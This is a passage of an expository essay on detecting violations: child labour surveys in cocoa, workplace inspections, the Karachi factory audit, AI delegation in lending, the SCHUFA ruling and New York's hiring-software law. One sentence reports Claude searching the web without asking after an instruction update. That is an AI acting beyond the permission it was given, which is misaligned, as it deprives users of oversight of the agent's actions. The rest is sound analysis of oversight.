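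Parents may deny that their children work because they fear the authorities, or fear that the company buying their cocoa will go elsewhere. Lichand and Wolf (2025), in *Measuring Child Labor*, tested how much this affects parents' answers in two cocoa regions of Côte d'Ivoire. They questioned pupils from 99 primary schools and, separately, the pupils' parents. They asked each child whether he or she had worked on a cocoa plantation for an hour or more in the past month, and each parent whether any of his or her children had. In the areas they could later compare with outside data, 45.5 per cent of the children and 16.2 per cent of the parents said yes. If everybody had told the truth, the parents' figure would have been at least as high as the children's, because parents were answering for all their children, including the pupil interviewed.

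To check who was wrong, Lichand and Wolf sought an independent figure from Enveritas, which certifies coffee and cocoa farms. Enveritas finds remote farms on satellite images and visits them during the harvest, when working children are hard to hide. Its interviewers question the farmer but can record child labour they see even if the farmer denies it. In the same areas, Enveritas found child labour in 47.8 per cent of households, which is statistically indistinguishable from the rate the children reported.

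The two percentages may be so close partly by luck. Enveritas visited different families half a year later, at the busiest time of the year, and asked whether any child between 6 and 16 helped on the farm, without limiting the question to the past month. These differences would tend to raise its figure, so some children may have exaggerated. The gap between parents and children in the same families does not depend on Enveritas, however. Forgetfulness explains that gap poorly, because in a wider sample from the same survey, children's and parents' answers differed by 23 percentage points on cocoa work but by only 8 on household chores, which carry no stigma.

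The same survey shows how parents' unreliable reports can mislead a government about its own policy. Some parents, chosen at random, had received text messages that encouraged schooling and discouraged child labour in the cocoa fields. The children's answers showed no significant effect, but the parents' answers showed child labour rising by about 9 percentage points from a base of 22 per cent, although this estimate is only weakly significant. Lichand and Wolf think that the friendly tone of the messages made parents more willing to admit that their children worked. A ministry that relied on the parents' answers might have cancelled the campaign for increasing child labour. A campaign that shamed parents could likewise look successful while their children went on working.

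This casts some doubt on the global trend as well. ILO and UNICEF estimate that child labour fell by more than 20 million between 2020 and 2024, but part of that fall could come from parents who have learned not to report their children's work. The survey is too narrow to show how large that part is, because it covered only children who had enrolled in school in two regions of one country.

Certificates do not solve the problem either. In *Addressing Social Desirability Bias When Measuring Child Labor Use*, Jouvin (2024) studied 4,458 Ivorian cocoa farmers whose farms were certified free of child labour. She used a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without the interviewer knowing who did. One group gets a list of harmless statements, such as "I own a radio", and says only how many are true. A second group gets the same list plus a statement about using child labour. If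 the first group averages 2.00 and the second 2.24, for example, then about 24 per cent of farmers must have counted the statement about child labour.

Jouvin estimated that 24 per cent of the farmers had help from a child under 16 with harvesting and breaking the pods in the past year, and that 25 per cent had paid at least one child for work on the farm. Both figures are about twice what farmers admitted when interviewers in the same study asked them directly. Lichand and Wolf point out that list experiments give rather imprecise estimates, so the factor of two is approximate. The method is also no use for enforcement, because it doesn't identify which farmers used child labour.

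### Machines, dust and diseases that appear later

Inspectors can detect some workplace hazards, such as a saw without a guard or a fire exit that won't open, just by looking. They need no witnesses or records, but they have to visit while the hazard is present. When they miss such a hazard, it is usually because it was absent during the visit. For example, a firm may leave a guard off a machine for most of the year because it slows down the work, then refit it for the inspection.

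Dust and fumes take more effort to detect. The most dangerous particles of stone dust are too fine to see, so a workshop that looks clean may be worse than a dirty one. To measure them, a specialist clips a small pump to a worker's clothes. The pump draws air through a filter during the shift, and a laboratory then analyses the filter. In the United States, the limit for respirable crystalline silica, which comes from cutting stone and concrete, is 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, averaged over eight hours.

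The averaging makes the time of the measurement important. Suppose a mason cuts stone for three hours in the morning, breathing air with 160 micrograms per cubic metre, and spends the other five hours on work with only 10. His average for the day is

(3 × 160 + 5 × 10) ÷ 8 ≈ 66

which is above the limit. An inspector who takes a sample after lunch measures 10 and finds nothing wrong. If she samples only while the saw is running, she measures 160 and greatly overstates the day's average. A sample of the whole shift avoids both errors but takes up a whole day, and the employer, who can see the pump, may decide that this is a good day to leave the stone uncut.

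Inspectors cannot detect on a visit a disease that will appear years later. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, typically develops decades after the worker breathed in the fibres. By then the worker has probably retired, and the firm may no longer exist. When a doctor reports the disease, the inspectorate learns about a hazard from decades earlier. Inspectors can only check current exposure and make sure that employers keep the results. American employers must keep exposure records for at least thirty years, so that a doctor or a court can later connect a disease with a workplace if someone measured the exposure at the time.

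Nobody has a full list of existing hazards, so researchers measure whether workers suffer fewer injuries after an inspection. This is difficult because inspectors often visit a firm when somebody has just been hurt there. Injury rates tend to fall after such a spike even without an inspection, so an ineffective inspection would appear to have helped.

California avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006, because its safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 uninspected ones, pairing workplaces in the same industry and region with similar numbers of employees. Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress, in testimony with the same title, that after a random inspection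 injuries fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. The reduction also appeared to last at least five years.

The three economists counted injuries from claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for medical care and lost wages. They avoided the injury logs that employers must keep, because inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order the firm to improve them. The firm then records more of its injuries, which makes it look as if the inspection made the workplace more dangerous. In the late 1980s, after the federal safety agency had fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor records, the injury rates reported by very large plants more than doubled. A new duty to keep records may similarly raise the number of known violations at first, because people have started writing them down.

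The study was slightly less randomized than its title suggests. Levine and his colleagues knew which firms Cal/OSHA had picked but not the full list it had picked from, so they had to find comparable firms themselves. In a review of the study, the U.S. Department of Labor noted that inspectors had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited, and that the comparison group might include firms that had been selected and then skipped. The department rated the causal evidence as moderate. It also noted that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely.

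The result does not show how likely inspectors are to detect a hazard. Injuries may have fallen because inspectors found dangerous machines, gave good advice, or reminded owners of the safety rules by visiting. Compensation claims also mainly reflect cuts, falls and other sudden injuries, so five years of claims would hardly show it if inspectors had missed every dust hazard in California.

The economic results matter at least as much to countries that worry about competition. Among the inspected firms, 4.4 per cent did not survive until 2006, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employment and payroll did not fall detectably. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero but compatible with anything from a fall of 8 per cent to a rise of 9 per cent, so a modest loss of sales cannot be ruled out.

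Levine also estimated how much an inspection saves. The average firm's compensation costs were $25,253 a year, so a 26 per cent saving over five years comes to about $33,000. Executives surveyed by an insurer estimated that the indirect costs of an injury, such as lost production, were two to five times the direct costs. Including these raises the saving to between $98,000 and $197,000 per inspection. Most of that total depends on the executives' guesses, but even the direct saving suggests that an inspection need not be a burden on a firm.

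### The certificate in Karachi

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, on 20 August, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions. Social Accountability International, the organisation behind the standard, gives this date in its *Q & A* (2012). Two inspectors had visited the factory, and the certificate meant that it met international standards in nine areas, including health and safety (Walsh and Greenhouse, *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*, 2012).

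Detecting the hazards that witnesses described after the Baldia factory fire required no air pump or laboratory. In Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012*, Karamat Ali, of a Pakistani institute for labour research, claimed that the owners had stored chemicals in the basement while all the exits and windows were sealed. A survivor told the Clean Clothes Campaign, which campaigns for garment workers' rights, that he had escaped by jumping thirty or forty feet.

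The parties disagree about how such a factory passed. The Italian company RINA, which issued the certificate, says that the factory complied with the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions changed afterwards. A man who had worked at the factory for five years told the Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers were there only on the days when auditors came. Both accounts could be true, since an auditor who saw the extinguishers in place would have found the factory in order. But sealed windows are harder to correct just for an audit than missing extinguishers. If the windows were already sealed in July, the auditors either did not look at them or did not object. If the owners sealed them later, even a perfect audit would have been out of date by the time of the fire.

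In 2020 a court in Karachi decided that the fire at the Ali Enterprise factory was arson and sentenced two men to death. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* objects that the judgment ignored the failures in the factory and in the industry's audits. For the purposes of inspection, the objection seems right, because so many people die in a fire when they can't get out, and they need fire exits whether or not the fire was arson.

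Neither the Karachi audit nor California's inspectorate should be treated as typical, and one disaster is little evidence of how often auditors miss a locked door. It probably matters, though, that the Californian inspectors were public officials who could penalise a firm, whereas a private auditor can at most withhold a certificate. It is also unclear how independent a private auditor is of the people who want that certificate. Pakistan had public inspectors too, and Dawn asked in its report what the labour department, which had the legal authority and duty to enforce the law, had been doing.

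### Farms, homes and informal work

A competent person who came at the right hour and was free to look around could find a sealed exit, a false time sheet or a thirteen-year-old cleaning a meat saw. Inspectors and auditors often miss such violations, even at large firms with a known address, a personnel department and regular visitors. Most of the evidence on inspections comes from firms of this kind. The Californian study, for example, covered only firms with at least ten employees that appeared in the state's insurance data.

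Detection is far less likely outside such firms, mainly because inspectors rarely visit. An informal workshop is not on the list from which an inspectorate picks its targets, so it has almost no chance of being inspected unless a neighbour complains. Its workers have no contracts or payslips, and an undeclared waiter in Greece has no work card. The official violation rate excludes such workplaces, so a country can improve its figures by inspecting only the firms it already knows about.

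Inspectors generally need consent or special permission to enter private homes. A factory visit may cover five hundred workers, but a household visit covers one cleaner or nanny, who has no colleagues to confirm her account and may lose her housing as well as her job if she complains. ILO and UNICEF acknowledge that even the household surveys behind the global estimates of child labour are likely to miss children who live outside ordinary families, such as victims of trafficking.

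Most working children are on farms, where child labour is hard to detect mainly because the farms are hard to reach. Anyone standing in a cocoa field can see a child carrying pods, but to get to some of these fields, interviewers from Enveritas had to find them on satellite images, then travel by motorcycle and cross rivers by boat. Few labour inspectorates in poor countries could pay for such a trip even once a year, and a single visit would miss most of a harvest that lasts for months.

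## What it means to hand a decision to AI, and why a visit may not show it

An inspector can reach a bank branch far more easily than a cocoa field, but could spend a week there without learning whether the loan officers or their software decided who got a loan. A firm or agency can hand more or less of a decision to AI, and at most levels of delegation a person still signs something.

### From advice to action without review

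Long before anyone sold AI agents, the engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for remote-controlled undersea work, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting AI agents by risk. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the idea by separating four jobs that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree.

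Suppose a plumber asks her bank for 15,000 euros to buy a van. The table shows how the bank would handle her application at successive levels of the scale, as the aviation safety website SKYbrary lists them.

| Level | What the computer does | What happens to the plumber's application |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | A loan officer reads her accounts and refuses the loan |
| 2–3 | Suggests options or ranks them | The officer chooses "refuse" from a ranked list |
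| 4 | Recommends one option | The screen shows "refuse", and the officer writes the letter if he agrees |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if a person approves | The officer clicks once, and the letter goes out |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto | The letter goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs a person | The letter goes out, and the officer gets a copy |
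| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only on request | The letter goes out, and the officer knows only if he looks it up |

At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

At every level, the plumber gets the same letter with the officer's name printed at the bottom, the branch has the same desks, and the file holds the same form with "reviewed" ticked. A surprise visit caught the furniture workshop because fourteen people were standing at their machines. Here the inspector would find an officer looking at a screen, as he does all day at every level above the first.

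The software's level also doesn't determine how much the bank has delegated, since an officer using level 4 software may agree with every recommendation without reading the file.

More recent scales deal with AI agents, programs that plan and carry out several steps on their own. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role. As an operator, the loan officer runs the case himself and asks the agent to summarise the plumber's bank statements. As a collaborator, he rings her about her order book while the agent checks her income. As a consultant, he answers the agent's questions about the local building trade, but the agent runs the case. As an approver, he hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs his signature for something consequential, such as a refusal. As an observer, he can read the agent's log and switch the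 agent off in an emergency, but he can't otherwise change what it does.

Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping", and leave the question open. Rubber stamping doesn't show up on their autonomy scale, which measures how far an agent is *designed* to work without its user. Suppose a bank's agent is designed to consult its user at every turn, but the officer using it answers every question with "fine". An inspector who relied on the manual would rate the agent two levels below the autonomy it has in practice.

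### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Read narrowly, it would cover the plumber's refusal at levels 7 and 8 but not at level 5, where an officer clicks. A bank could then avoid the rule by paying somebody to click.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed a related loophole in 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

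Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person concerned. Nobody disputed that a computer had produced the score. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), it was less clear whether a score counts as a decision, since a bank still has to say yes or no.

The Court held that calculating a credit score can itself be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble extends the word to measures that significantly affect a person, which is broad enough to include a calculated probability of repayment. The German court that referred the case had found that the bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The Court reasoned that if the lender draws that strongly on the score, the score significantly affects the applicant, so calculating it is the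 decision.

The judges also worried about circumvention. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency could calculate scores without observing any of the safeguards. The applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because it would officially have made no decision. The bank could not give her one either, because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculated the score.

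An automated decision is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards, including the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person affected invokes it. This matters for enforcement because a rejected applicant rarely knows enough to complain.

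The ruling helps the plumber most if the score comes from an outside agency. The Court considered an arrangement of three parties, and its reasoning less certainly applies when the bank's own software makes the recommendation and the bank's own officer approves it, although the temptation to get around the rule is the same.

The test of drawing "strongly" on a score is also hard to apply. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its officers may look only at the score, or they may read every file carefully and find that people with low scores do have trouble repaying. The bank has handed over the decision only in the first case. An inspector would have to establish which case applies, whereas the Court could rely on the German court's finding.

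Article 22 of the GDPR may itself change. The European Commission has proposed a revision that would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a first compromise draft among the member states dropped that change. The member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)). Talks with the European Parliament will begin only once its members have agreed on their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

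### How well people check what they sign

A signature protects the plumber only if the person signing would notice a mistake. In a preliminary paper, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 813 managers in personnel and finance would notice mistakes. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents, either job descriptions or budgets, that contained deliberate errors. The drafts were identical, but some managers read that they had produced them with an AI tool, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and others that a human employee called Alex had.

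The researchers scored each review between 0 and 1, combining the share of errors that the manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. Managers who believed they were checking an AI tool's work averaged 0.48. The time limit explains some of this, because managers missed every error in the documents they did not open. The average was almost the same for the drafts attributed to Alex, so poor checking is not limited to AI work. But software can give a reviewer hundreds of drafts a day, while a human colleague writes only a few.

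The label did seem to matter to managers whose organisations list AI agents on their organisation charts or workflow charts, a group that made up about 23 per cent of the initial survey. Among managers from such organisations, calling the author an AI employee rather than a tool lowered the review score by 7 points, from a base of 44 out of 100. They also held themselves less responsible for the documents, by 9 percentage points, and the AI system more responsible, by 8. If the group's share was the same in the experiment, only about sixty of these managers saw each label, so another sample might well give a different figure.

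Wiles and colleagues relate this to the distinction the economists Aghion and Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, the right to approve, and real authority, the effective control that comes from having the information and the initiative. The loan officer keeps his formal authority up to level 5 of the older scale, but may have lost his real authority well before that.

The experiment also shows that managers check less when checking could cost them money. In the comparison group, 98 per cent asked for an additional review when it was free, compared with 45 per cent when they risked paying for an unnecessary one.

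Medical data allow a more direct comparison of people with and without AI. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) examines one clinician's results from a larger collection of diagnoses. A case counted as correct only if all 14 findings matched the experts' labels. Alone, the clinician got 17 of 38 cases right. The AI got 14 right, and the clinician with access to the AI's output got 15, in about a third less time. A difference of two cases may be chance, but it is what one would expect if the clinician accepted some of the AI's errors to save time.

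In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues from evidence of this kind that people are mostly unable to oversee software in the way government rules expect. Governments often let an agency use software in decisions about people on condition that an official oversees it. Green argues that this condition does harm, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable without correcting it, and the official who signed can take the blame for the system's errors. He would instead make agencies show beforehand that the software is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

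The certificate in Karachi similarly reassured buyers but did not get any exits opened. Still, Green's first claim is easier to support than his second. Experiments can measure how many errors reviewers miss, but it is hard to know whether an agency would have gone without the software if no oversight rule had made it seem acceptable. And a reviewer who catches one error in three still helps the people in those cases.

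### When careful checking does not pay

Poor checking looks like laziness or misplaced trust. Huang and colleagues show with a mathematical model that a worker with neither fault may also stop checking. The worker chooses d, the probability of handing a case to the AI, and s, the effort spent on checking what comes back. Let w be the chance that the worker alone gets a case right, a the chance that the AI does, and φ(s) the chance that checking reveals an error by the AI. A case then comes out right with probability

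(1 − d) × w + d × a + d × (1 − a) × φ(s) × w

The last term covers cases in which the AI was wrong but the worker noticed and successfully redid the work. The worker weighs this probability against the effort of deciding, checking and redoing. For any given level of checking, the worker's net benefit rises or falls in a straight line as d increases. The best choice is therefore an extreme, and the worker delegates either every case or none.

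The paper's illustrative values show how abrupt the switch can be. A worker alone is right in 75 per cent of cases and the AI in 65 per cent. The worker gains 8 from a correct result and loses 6 from a wrong one. The most thorough check reduces the payoff by 1, as does deciding a case by hand for two hypothetical loan officers, Meyer and Schulz. They differ only in their skill at spotting errors, which is 0.35 for Meyer and 0.36 for Schulz in the model.

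Meyer does best by deciding every case himself, while Schulz does best by handing every case to the AI and checking each one, which reveals about 35 per cent of the AI's errors. Her results are correct about 74 per cent of the time, slightly less often than Meyer's, but she has less work.

A third officer, Brandt, can't spot errors at all. He decides by hand as long as a case takes less than 1.4 in effort. If cases take slightly more than that, he does best by signing everything unread, and his success rate falls from 75 to 65 per cent. A better AI lowers this threshold. If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, Brandt stops reading once a case takes more than 0.7.

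The bank judges its officers by results, and it would hardly notice the difference between Meyer's 75 per cent and Schulz's 74. If the bank could observe the checking directly, it could reward officers for it, and in the model such rewards make them check more.

The switch is sharp because the model assumes a straight line. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises ever faster with the amount delegated, some workers delegate only part of their cases and the change becomes smoother. The clinician's figures do not test the model, since the researchers used them only to show how to estimate its parameters. Real officers probably hand over the easy cases and keep the difficult ones. Even so, the model gives inspectors a reason not to generalise from one officer. Meyer and Schulz have the same software and instructions, and an inspector who interviewed only Meyer would conclude that the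 branch delegates nothing.

### What hides delegation from an inspector

An inspector can measure working time in hours, but there is no agreed unit for delegation. Besides the ten-level scale and the five roles, *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) includes a scale from 0 to 4, based on four kinds of authority. The scales also use the same terms differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several, including one in which the AI is the "consultant" at level 2 and another in which the user is the "consultant" at level 3. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with machines, also doubt that models of this type describe what operators do in complex systems.

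Counting decisions instead of levels raises its own problems. Suppose a bank's software decides on 900 loans of 2,000 euros each, and its staff decide on 100 loans of 100,000 euros each. The bank has delegated 90 per cent of its decisions but only about 15 per cent of the money. If setting the interest rate counts as a separate decision and the software sets it for every loan, the share of decisions rises to 95 per cent, although nothing at the bank has changed. A treaty that capped delegation at 50 per cent would mean little until the parties agreed on what to count.

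Delegation also leaves no physical trace that an inspector could detect with an air-sampling pump clipped to a worker's clothes. The plumber, unlike the girl with acid burns, has no visible injury that a teacher might report. The computing probably takes place in a data centre in another city or country, so a right to enter the bank gives an inspector access to little more than screens.

A supplier can change what a bank's software does overnight without anybody at the bank noticing, whereas a saw without a guard stays that way until somebody fits one. The essay *Plotting the Tasks Users Delegate to AI is Key for Product Planning* gives a small example, in which the AI model Claude searched the web without asking first after an update to its standing instructions. A similar update to the bank's software could move a class of refusals from level 5 to level 6. Feng and colleagues propose that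 independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and they accept that a new tool, model or working environment can invalidate the certificate. With frequent updates, a certificate could be out of date within weeks, and the certifier would often have to reassess the agent.

Finally, much delegation happens without anyone ordering it. An officer starts by asking a chatbot to summarise long files. The summaries are good, so he stops opening the files, and anything a summary omits no longer affects his decision. Later he lets the chatbot draft his reasons, and then he asks it what he should decide. No manager approved any of this, and the officer might honestly say that he decides every case. Programmers can go further by changing a single setting. The same essay mentions a mode of the coding agent Claude Code, nicknamed "YOLO mode", in which the agent acts without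 asking permission. A bank's written policy would not reveal either habit.

### The case for logs

There is a good argument that this is too pessimistic and that delegation could be easier to audit than working hours. An inspector has to reconstruct late shifts because a workshop doesn't record what happens in it, whereas software can routinely log its own operation. A log can show which data the program used, which version was running, what it recommended, when the officer opened the file and when he clicked. If the log shows that he approved 212 refusals in one morning and kept each file open for four seconds, the inspector has little need to interview him to establish that he was delegating the decisions.

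With logs, an authority can also check every case instead of a sample. Greek firms already send clock-in times to a state system, and a bank could send its decision log to an authority every night. The inspection probability for anything in the log would then be close to 1, which no labour inspectorate could achieve with visits. An auditor can also resubmit the plumber's application with a different postcode to see whether the recommendation changes, as long as the bank has kept the old version of the program. Labour inspectors have no equivalent test, because they cannot rerun a past night shift with one worker fewer.

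The argument is strongest where delegation is most complete. At levels 7 and 8, no person takes part before the letter goes out, so a full log contains nearly everything about the decision. A regulator who wanted only to ban action without review could probably enforce that ban better than they could enforce a limit on overtime.

Complete logs would largely solve the problem of the missing trace if the state holds a copy that the firm can't edit. Version numbers would show when an update arrived, though somebody still has to test what it changed. Where a supplier runs the software, the authority also needs the supplier's log, and the supplier may claim trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did. A duty of confidentiality like the one labour inspectors have could probably meet that objection.

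Logs would let the authority count loans, euros or clicks, but legislators would still have to decide which of these to limit. Logs also miss whatever happens outside the logged system. If a loan officer photographs a file and asks a chatbot on his own phone what to do, the bank's log shows only that he had the file open for three minutes before deciding.

A log also cannot show whether an officer thought about a decision before approving it. An officer who had a file open for forty seconds may have read it carefully or may have been doing something else. If the authority set a minimum reading time, officers would learn to keep files open that long without reading them.

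The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject, is more informative but needs a lot of data. Suppose the software is right in 97 per cent of cases, and an officer who reads every file spots a third of the errors and never changes a correct recommendation. He will change about one recommendation in a hundred. In a week with 100 files, there is a 37 per cent chance that he changes none, which would make his log look like that of a colleague who reads nothing. Over 5,000 files, he would make about fifty changes and the colleague would make none, unless the colleague occasionally rejected a recommendation to appear diligent. To tell the two apart, the inspector would need cases whose correct answers she already knew.

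The inspector would also need a right to see the log. As with time registers, that right depends on a law requiring the firm to keep the log.

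## What disclosure and inspection laws for workplace software have achieved

Few laws yet let an inspector demand the log of a firm's decision software. Legislators have mostly started with the milder requirement that firms and agencies disclose what software they use, and they usually let the firm or agency decide whether it has anything to disclose. Some newer laws let outsiders ask for explanations or for access to the software itself, but most of these have only just taken effect or are not yet in force.

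### New York's law on hiring software

New York City has tried disclosure the longest. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores, ranks or sorts people for hiring or promotion. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer who uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, must post a summary of the results on its website, and must tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool on them.

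The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, this happens when the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. This comes close to a legal definition of AI delegation, and whether a tool meets it depends as much on how the firm uses the tool as on the software itself. For example, two accountancy firms might rent the same program to score every applicant and use the same online application form. If one firm gives the score 40 per cent of the weight, the interview 35 and references 25, the law applies to it. If the other swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law does not apply.

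Each employer decides for itself which case it is in. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision. Even an honest employer may find the decision difficult, because recruiters seldom write down how much weight they give each criterion. A firm whose policy gives the interview the most weight may in practice interview only the people with high scores.

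To find out what employers did with this freedom, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits and notices of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students posed as job seekers and searched each employer's website and its pages on two job sites for up to half an hour. They did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants. The sample also leaned towards firms that hire Cornell graduates, so a study of warehouses or restaurants might have had different results.

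| | Employers | Published audits | Published notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents.

The students found no published audit for about 95 per cent of the employers, but that doesn't show that those employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have had the audit done and kept the result to itself. If 6 per cent of the employers advertising in the city used a covered tool, most of those complied, but if 60 per cent did, fewer than one in ten complied. The students' figures are consistent with both. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which an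 outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether anything is missing. The Spanish overtime registers had the same flaw.

The consumer organisation Consumer Reports then e-mailed the employers. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The law had therefore changed at least one firm's behaviour, which no outsider could have learned from its website. Another employer published a bias audit but stated in a long disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law did not cover the tool.

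The audits employers did publish look suspiciously good. A bias audit reports impact ratios, which divide the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 calls for a closer look. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it.

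Interviews are weaker evidence than a count, but employers' incentives are consistent with what the interviews found. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a terrible result without breaking any city rule, but publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination under federal law. The city's penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues calculate as a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more. In Becker's condition, the gain from breaking the rule includes avoiding the lawsuit, and this gain is largest for the firms with the most biased tools.

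The audits also have technical limits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Most employers rent their tools, and typically neither the employer nor its auditor can see the supplier's training data or how the program works internally. Some employers posted the same report as their supplier, so the 18 audits included only 13 different reports.

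By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 published reports covering 116 bias audits. These reports gave the public more information about hiring software than it had before the law. But a bias audit tests whether a tool favours certain groups and doesn't measure how often recruiters depart from the tool's advice, so an employer could comply fully even if its staff approved every rejection without reading it.

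### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the enforcement ineffective.

The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. (Their firm advises employers on such audits, so it has some interest in stricter enforcement.)

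If all 17 are real violations, the department's detection probability was about one in seventeen at best, even though anyone could open the documents in a browser. A fine would then have to be seventeen times the gain from a violation to deter even a firm that was certain to be reviewed. However, the 17 are only potential violations, and the department has not committed to investigating all of them, so the true detection probability may be higher.

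How the department chose the 32 companies matters even more. It took them from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, which listed companies that had already posted audits. It therefore checked employers who had in effect declared themselves covered. An employer who had posted nothing ran almost no risk of being checked unless somebody complained.

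In June 2025 the DCWP testified that it had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue with an "education-first" approach. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints route by calling the city's general information line, and DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the staff's calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt recount that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Routing calls correctly would help only a little, because few rejected applicants know enough to complain.

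The department also left its own investigation workbook unused. It did not consult the city's technology office when assessing possible violations, although National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the two had an arrangement for such help.

It is less clear what the department was allowed to do. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. Another law firm, WilmerHale, says in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) that the head of the department can issue subpoenas (orders to hand over evidence), though it describes this power mainly in connection with consumer protection. The department can read a company's website without a subpoena.

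In its reply, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because an agency that receives few complaints and seldom looks for violations itself would see little evidence either way. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. Its promises included interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools, which would be the closest step yet to an inspection visit. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

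According to WilmerHale, the department now has a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and staff, and a new research division for investigations that depend on data. The firm expects the department to pursue automated decision-making, among other areas. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), in the New York newspaper The Chief, reports that the commissioner's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. A stricter department could correct most of the failures the Comptroller found, but to show that a silent employer had broken the law, it would still have to prove how much weight a recruiter gave to a score.

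### Registers of government software

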